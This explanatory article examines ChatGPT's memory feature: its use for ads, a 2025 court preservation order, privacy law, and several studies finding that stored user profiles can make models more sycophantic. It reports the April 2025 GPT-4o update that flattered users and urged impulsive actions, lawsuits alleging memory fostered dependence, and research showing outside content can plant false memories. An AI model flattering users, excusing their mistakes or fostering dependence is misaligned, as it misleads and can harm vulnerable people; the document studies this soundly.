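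OpenAI keeps ads away from conversations about health, mental health and politics, but it does not rule out using a remembered health detail to choose an ad in a chat about something else. Garimella recommended studying memory before OpenAI tied it to an advertising product, because a record of what people worry about, struggle with or want to buy resembles an advertising profile. By October 2026 OpenAI had connected memory to advertising, though it did not initially offer personalized ads in the European Economic Area or Switzerland.

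### The 2025 court order

For several months in 2025, a court order overrode OpenAI's usual deletion schedule. The New York Times and other news organizations were suing the company, and on 13 May the court ordered it to "preserve and segregate all output log data". OpenAI quoted and challenged the order in *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation et al Entry 598* (2025), arguing that the order disregarded users' privacy choices.

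According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans and many of the businesses that build on OpenAI's models, but not Enterprise or Edu. OpenAI had to keep even chats that users had deleted. The article does not mention saved memories. Since the model writes each memory as a message to bio, the preserved logs may have included them, but OpenAI has not confirmed this.

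The obligation to keep new data ended on 26 September 2025. In an update on 22 October, OpenAI said it still held a limited set of user data from April to September 2025, in separate storage that only a small legal and security team could open. It no longer had to keep conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom under the order. A chat that any other user deleted that summer, including one that had produced a memory, could still exist months later.

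### European data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them. Participants in Dash and colleagues' study used this right to get their records. The law also requires companies to keep personal data accurate and lets people have errors corrected.

Loomba and Leong illustrate how the accuracy rule applies to memory with a user who is allergic to gluten and asks for a bakery because a friend loves sponge cake. The system might wrongly conclude that the user can now eat gluten, and base later recommendations on that mistake. California's privacy law also gives people a right to correct their data, and it expressly counts conclusions that a company draws to profile someone as personal information. Errors can also come from outside content, which researchers have shown can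 plant false memories.

People whom users mention to ChatGPT are in a weaker position than users, because they are unlikely to know that ChatGPT has saved anything about them and so have little chance to use their rights. Garimella overstates the legal problem in writing that they cannot request deletion, because the GDPR protects people whether or not they are a company's customers.

Ireland's privacy regulator, the Data Protection Commission, handles GDPR complaints against OpenAI's Irish company. A document from the regulator (Data Protection Commission, 2025) describes a complaint that a person filed with the Dutch authority in October 2023. The Dutch authority passed it to Ireland in April 2024.

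The Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalized intelligence tools* (4 December 2026) covers AI tools that connect to people's email and messages. It reports that several companies had planned to train models on private communications obtained through these tools but have now promised not to. The commission considers such training a breach of the GDPR, partly because it intrudes on people who never used the tool. It did not name the companies, so it is unclear whether OpenAI was among them. The promises concern training, so they would not by themselves prevent a company from using a connected mailbox to personalize replies.

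## Whether memory makes ChatGPT more flattering and its users more dependent

Critics of ChatGPT's memory fear that it distorts advice as well as exposing private details. They argue that when the model has a stored profile of a user's beliefs and tastes, it echoes them and agrees with the user more than it should. People enjoy feeling understood, so they return, reveal more, and gradually rely on ChatGPT for what friends or professionals used to provide.

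ChatGPT's memory is partly meant to record preferences, so it is hard to dispute that ChatGPT holds such a profile. Researchers have tested the claim about agreement several times, but mostly with memory systems other than ChatGPT's. Dependence is harder to test, and the most serious claims about it appear in lawsuits.

### Advice from a model that has a profile

Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) used real conversations in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*. They built a chatbot on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini, and 38 students at American colleges spent two weeks asking it whatever they would normally ask a chatbot, averaging 90 queries each.

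The researchers then put ten requests for personal advice to five models. They adapted the requests from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong, and chose only cases in which the forum had decided the poster was wrong. One request ended by asking, "Was I wrong for not reacting more enthusiastically?" An answer counted as sycophantic if it did not suggest that the user had done anything wrong. Each model answered without context, with a student's chats, and with a memory profile extracted from those chats.

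| Model | Sycophantic answers without context | Change with the student's chats | Change with a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No significant change |

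These effects are large. With a profile, Gemini excused the user in roughly three-quarters of cases, up from under a third without one. GPT-4o judged the answers and matched the majority view of three human annotators 81.5% of the time.

For three of the models, the profile had a much larger effect than the chats it came from, even though the chats contained more about the student. Jain and colleagues suspect this was because the profile came with an instruction to personalize the answer. Two other results suggest that knowledge of the user was not the main cause. Models that had judged a student's personality more accurately were not significantly more sycophantic. Filling the context with unrelated conversations about facts and writing tasks also raised the rate of sycophancy, by 9 points for Gemini and 15 for Llama.

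Knowledge of the user mattered more in politics. The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 Mini to explain a possible US government policy on a subject such as immigration or taxes, and students rated how close each explanation came to their own views. Giving the models a student's chats made no significant difference overall. But when a model had inferred the student's politics very accurately, the rating was a quarter to half a point higher on a four-point scale than when it had inferred nothing. A model can offer liberals and conservatives different policies without telling either group anything false, but each group then hears less of the other's case.

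The result for GPT-5.1 is encouraging for OpenAI, although that model still excused the user 41% of the time without memory. It also provides little direct evidence about ChatGPT, because the researchers tested the models through the developer interface, which does not include ChatGPT's memory.

### Notes that keep a mistake and lose its correction

In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) tested language models on 398 science and medicine questions with agreed answers and 200 moral dilemmas on which people largely agree. For each question, they had language models write a conversation in which a user holds a plausible but mistaken belief. They then asked a model the question with no added context, after the full conversation, or with notes that a memory system had taken from the conversation. The study tested Mem0, MemOS and Zep, which are memory systems that developers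 can add to their own chatbots, but did not test ChatGPT's memory.

Their main measure is the share of initially correct answers that switch to the user's error:

sycophancy rate = P(yᵢ = yᵢ\* | yᵢ⁰ = ŷᵢ)

For question *i*, ŷᵢ is the correct answer, yᵢ⁰ is the model's answer without context, yᵢ is its answer with context, and yᵢ\* is the user's mistaken answer. The vertical bar means "given that". Among the questions the model got right without context, the rate is the fraction it answers with the user's mistake when given context.

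OpenAI's GPT-5.2 got 94.8% of the 200 moral questions right without context, or about 190.

| What GPT-5.2 received | Sycophancy rate | Switched answers, out of about 190 |
|---|---|---|
| The full conversation | 5.7% | 11 |
| Notes from Zep | 18.1% | 34 |
| Notes from MemOS | 34.3% | 65 |
| Notes from Mem0 | 41.2% | 78 |

The effect was much smaller in science and medicine, where the rate rose from 1.1% with the full conversation to 3.5% with Mem0.

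A few notes mislead a model more than the whole conversation does, and Bensal and colleagues attribute this to what the notes leave out. Suppose a user says that people may keep a wallet they find, and the assistant explains why they should return it. Mem0 works mainly from what the user says, so it may record the user's opinion and drop the assistant's objection. In a later chat, the model sees the opinion with no sign that anyone disputed it.

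Further tests support this explanation. When the simulated assistant criticized the user's error instead of supporting it, the rate on moral questions fell only from 43.7% to 42.1% with Mem0. With Zep, which seems to preserve more of the assistant's side of the conversation, it fell from 24.8% to 15.7%. If the user then accepted the criticism, the rate with Mem0 dropped to 6.9%, presumably because the user's own words contained the correction.

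How the model receives the notes also matters. When the researchers presented the same notes as earlier chat instead of as memories, the average rate on moral questions across the three systems fell from 31.2% to 20.0%. This fits Jain and colleagues' suspicion that the instructions around a profile cause some of the harm.

The researchers tried three remedies on Mem0, which had a sycophancy rate of 41.0% on the moral questions. Warning the model that memories might contain misconceptions reduced the rate to 26.5%. Giving Mem0 the assistant's messages as well as the user's reduced it to 20.3%, and replacing Mem0's notes with a summary of both sides of the conversation, at about the same length, reduced it to 12.8%. The last two remedies also slightly improved the system's score on a separate test of recall. Neither is ready for use, because Mem0 tended to record the assistant's corrections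 as the user's own beliefs, and the summaries had no way to reconcile new information with old.

ChatGPT's 2025 profile had a similar gap, because the list of recent chats that Rehberger extracted left out ChatGPT's replies. Any objection ChatGPT had raised would be missing from that list, though other parts of the profile might have kept it. The 2026 system may do better, but OpenAI's published scores don't show whether ChatGPT adopts a user's mistakes.

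### Smaller effects and a result in the other direction

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), by Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta, counts agreement as a fault only when the user's claim does not deserve it. The researchers wrote 3,298 messages designed to get a model to agree with particular fictional users. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the matching user directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points on average across 14 models. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

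A profile of the wrong person made little difference to agreement, and a long stretch of unrelated mathematics and science slightly reduced it. The match between profile and user therefore mattered here, as the critics' argument predicts. The effect was weaker when a long conversation came between the profile and the message, with agreement only 2.4 to 3.5 points above the level without personalization. ChatGPT's saved memories come before the user's first message, so their influence might also be strongest early in a chat.

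*Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (Kelley and Riedl, 2026) partly contradicts the critics. Kelley and Riedl gave nine models, none of them OpenAI's, random descriptions of a user, with details such as age, education and personality. Another model then compared answers written with and without the description, and a score of 50% would mean no difference.

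On open-ended requests for advice, the personalized answer was more accepting of the user's view of the problem in only 27% of comparisons. The models used the personal details to question the user's framing, though the personalized answer also offered more emotional validation in 66% of comparisons. In debates, the same kind of description made the personalized answer more open to the user's position 70% of the time. Kelley and Riedl attribute the difference to the model's role, since an adviser has a reason to challenge someone, while a peer has a reason to avoid conflict.

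Kelley and Riedl also used conflicts from the same Reddit forum as Jain and colleagues, and found that personalization did not shift the blame away from the user. The two studies may be compatible, because Kelley and Riedl gave their models a random character sketch and no instruction about using it, while Jain and colleagues gave theirs a profile drawn from real chats and an instruction to personalize. If the instruction causes the indulgence, a company can change that instruction fairly easily.

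More broadly, models use memories when they have no reason to. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) tested models with questions unrelated to the user's stored preferences and scored how well they kept personal details out of the answers. GPT-4o Mini scored nearly 100 out of 100 without memory and 48 with the memory system Mem0. Its score for resisting false factual claims fell from 81 to 44. *OP-Bench* also found that memory systems retrieved notes even for unrelated questions, and that models gave those notes more than twice as much weight, relative to their length, as the question. Willison's unwanted Half Moon Bay sign looks like a harmless example of this problem.

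These experiments make it likely that a profile can increase sycophancy, but probably not by a fixed amount, because the model, the instructions and the content of the notes all change the result. Most of the users were fictional, and the real students in Jain and colleagues' study did not ask for the advice themselves.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

ChatGPT became markedly more sycophantic after OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind it, on 24 and 25 April 2025. Two weeks earlier, ChatGPT had begun drawing on all past chats. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

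The timing made memory an obvious possible cause of the flattery. Willison (2025), who had distrusted the feature from the start, concluded from OpenAI's explanation that memory might have contributed but was not definitively the cause.

That explanation, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), mentions memory twice. It first lists memory, user feedback and fresher data among the things the update was meant to handle better. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone but that together they may have made the model more sycophantic. The explanation gives the most detail about a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. It does not explain what the change to memory was.

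The second mention is about memory in use. OpenAI wrote that "in some cases, user memory contributes to exacerbating the effects of sycophancy", but that it had no evidence of a broad increase. It did not name memory as the cause of the problem. The lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring, because OpenAI also admitted that its checks before release had included no specific test for sycophancy.

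OpenAI's remedy was to go back to an earlier version of GPT-4o, which it described as more balanced. It left chat history in place, and Willison was still extracting his profile from it in May. Memory alone was therefore not enough to produce the extreme behaviour of late April, though it may have made that behaviour stronger for some users.

### Dependence and the lawsuits

On 26 August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI in California. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) called it the first suit of its kind against the company.

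The parents' *First Amended Complaint* lists "a persistent memory that stockpiled intimate personal details" among the features that OpenAI allegedly designed to foster psychological dependency, along with flattery, humanlike empathy and constant availability. It also alleges that the memory system had recorded Raine's age and his statement that ChatGPT was his "primary lifeline". This implies a different failing, that ChatGPT had information that should have prompted it to protect him but did not act on it. Without memory, ChatGPT could not have fostered dependence by recalling personal details, but it would also have lost those warnings between chats.

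OpenAI denies responsibility. According to The Decoder, it argued in court that Raine had broken its terms of use and deliberately worked around its safety filters, and that ChatGPT had pointed him to sources of help more than 100 times. In the filing, quoted by TechSpot, OpenAI attributed the harm at least partly to his "misuse" of the product. OpenAI also said the complaint quoted his chats selectively, and it gave the court the transcripts under seal, according to LexisNexis.

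The dates limit what this case can show about the later forms of memory. Raine had a Plus subscription and died on 11 April 2025, one day after OpenAI began rolling out chat-history memory to Pro subscribers, so the memory at issue must have been mostly, and perhaps entirely, the older list of saved notes.

The *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), filed in June over the death of a user named Alice, alleges more broadly that GPT-4o collected intimate data about people's mental states and relationships and used it to keep them engaged. These are one side's claims. The Center for Humane Technology, an advocacy group whose *Litigation Case Study* highlights memory in the Raine case, also advised the plaintiffs' lawyers.

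Even if every allegation were true, memory's effect would be difficult to separate from that of the rest of the product. The Raine complaint states that Raine's use rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 by April, and links the increase to a February change in OpenAI's safety rules. It also blames the model's empathy and flattery. Heavy users give ChatGPT more to remember, so a link between detailed profiles and dependence could arise even if memory had no effect. A convincing test would be to switch memory on or off at random for otherwise similar users, then compare how often they returned and how much they relied on ChatGPT after several months.

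Some evidence links flattery to dependence. Kelley and Riedl cite a study by Cheng and colleagues, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, which found that sycophantic answers made people more confident that they had behaved well and less willing to repair a conflict. If memory makes ChatGPT more sycophantic, it could also make users more dependent. But a model can flatter users it remembers nothing about, so the finding does not show how much memory adds to the effect.

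### How Turley and Simo replied

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, and some users reacted as if someone had died. One wrote of losing "my only friend". OpenAI soon brought the old model back for paying users. Heath asked Nick Turley about these reactions in *The head of ChatGPT on AI attachment, ads, and what’s next*. Turley said that OpenAI had long worried about people relying too much on AI, but that the strength of feeling about one model was a surprise.

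This episode is some evidence that memory is not the main source of attachment. ChatGPT stores memories outside the model, so these users had presumably kept their notes and past chats when they lost GPT-4o. They missed its manner, and Turley had heard people mention its warmth in particular. Memory may still have deepened their attachment while they had GPT-4o.

Turley said such friendships were a side effect and not what the company had wanted to build. OpenAI had consulted more than 90 experts and introduced reminders for people who used ChatGPT to an extreme degree. Its test for the product was whether staff would recommend it without reservation to a relative who was struggling. Turley also argued that OpenAI had no particular incentive to maximize the time people spent in ChatGPT, because it earned money from subscriptions: "There's no other angle there." That argument became weaker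 six months later, when OpenAI began testing ads, because more time in an app with ads usually means more chances to show them.

In a post for the November 2025 release of GPT-5.1, Simo conceded the critics' point about flattery, writing that personalization would not help if it "only reinforces your worldview or tells you what you want to hear". Simo imagined being able to edit a husband's traits so that he always agreed, and thought it obvious why that would be a bad idea. Simo also wrote that cases in which attachment harmed people's relationships or well-being were extremely rare but mattered deeply. Simo said people inside OpenAI were still debating where to draw the line between long-term value and short-term satisfaction.

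Kelley and Riedl tested a version of that trade-off by having a simulated user press a model, over ten rounds, to favour an immediate preference over the user's long-term goal. The model gave in more often when the arguments drew on the user's personal experience, but not when it was given a description of the user. Someone who wants permission to skip training for a race might get it more easily by citing a hard week than by arguing in general terms.

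Attachment to ChatGPT is not always harmful. Under Simo's post, one reader called ChatGPT "the Hobbes to my Calvin" and said that having it available at three in the morning left them with more patience for other people. This is only one person's account, but hours of use alone would not distinguish this reader from someone withdrawing from friends.

In May 2026, OpenAI made GPT-5.5 Instant the default model in ChatGPT. It draws more on past chats, files and Gmail, initially for Plus and Pro subscribers on the web. Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) warned that the changes could make people rely on ChatGPT more. OpenAI says the same update cut false claims by about half on high-stakes questions in areas such as medicine, law and finance. If so, some extra reliance would be reasonable, but Axios pointed out that people may also become less alert to the errors that remain.
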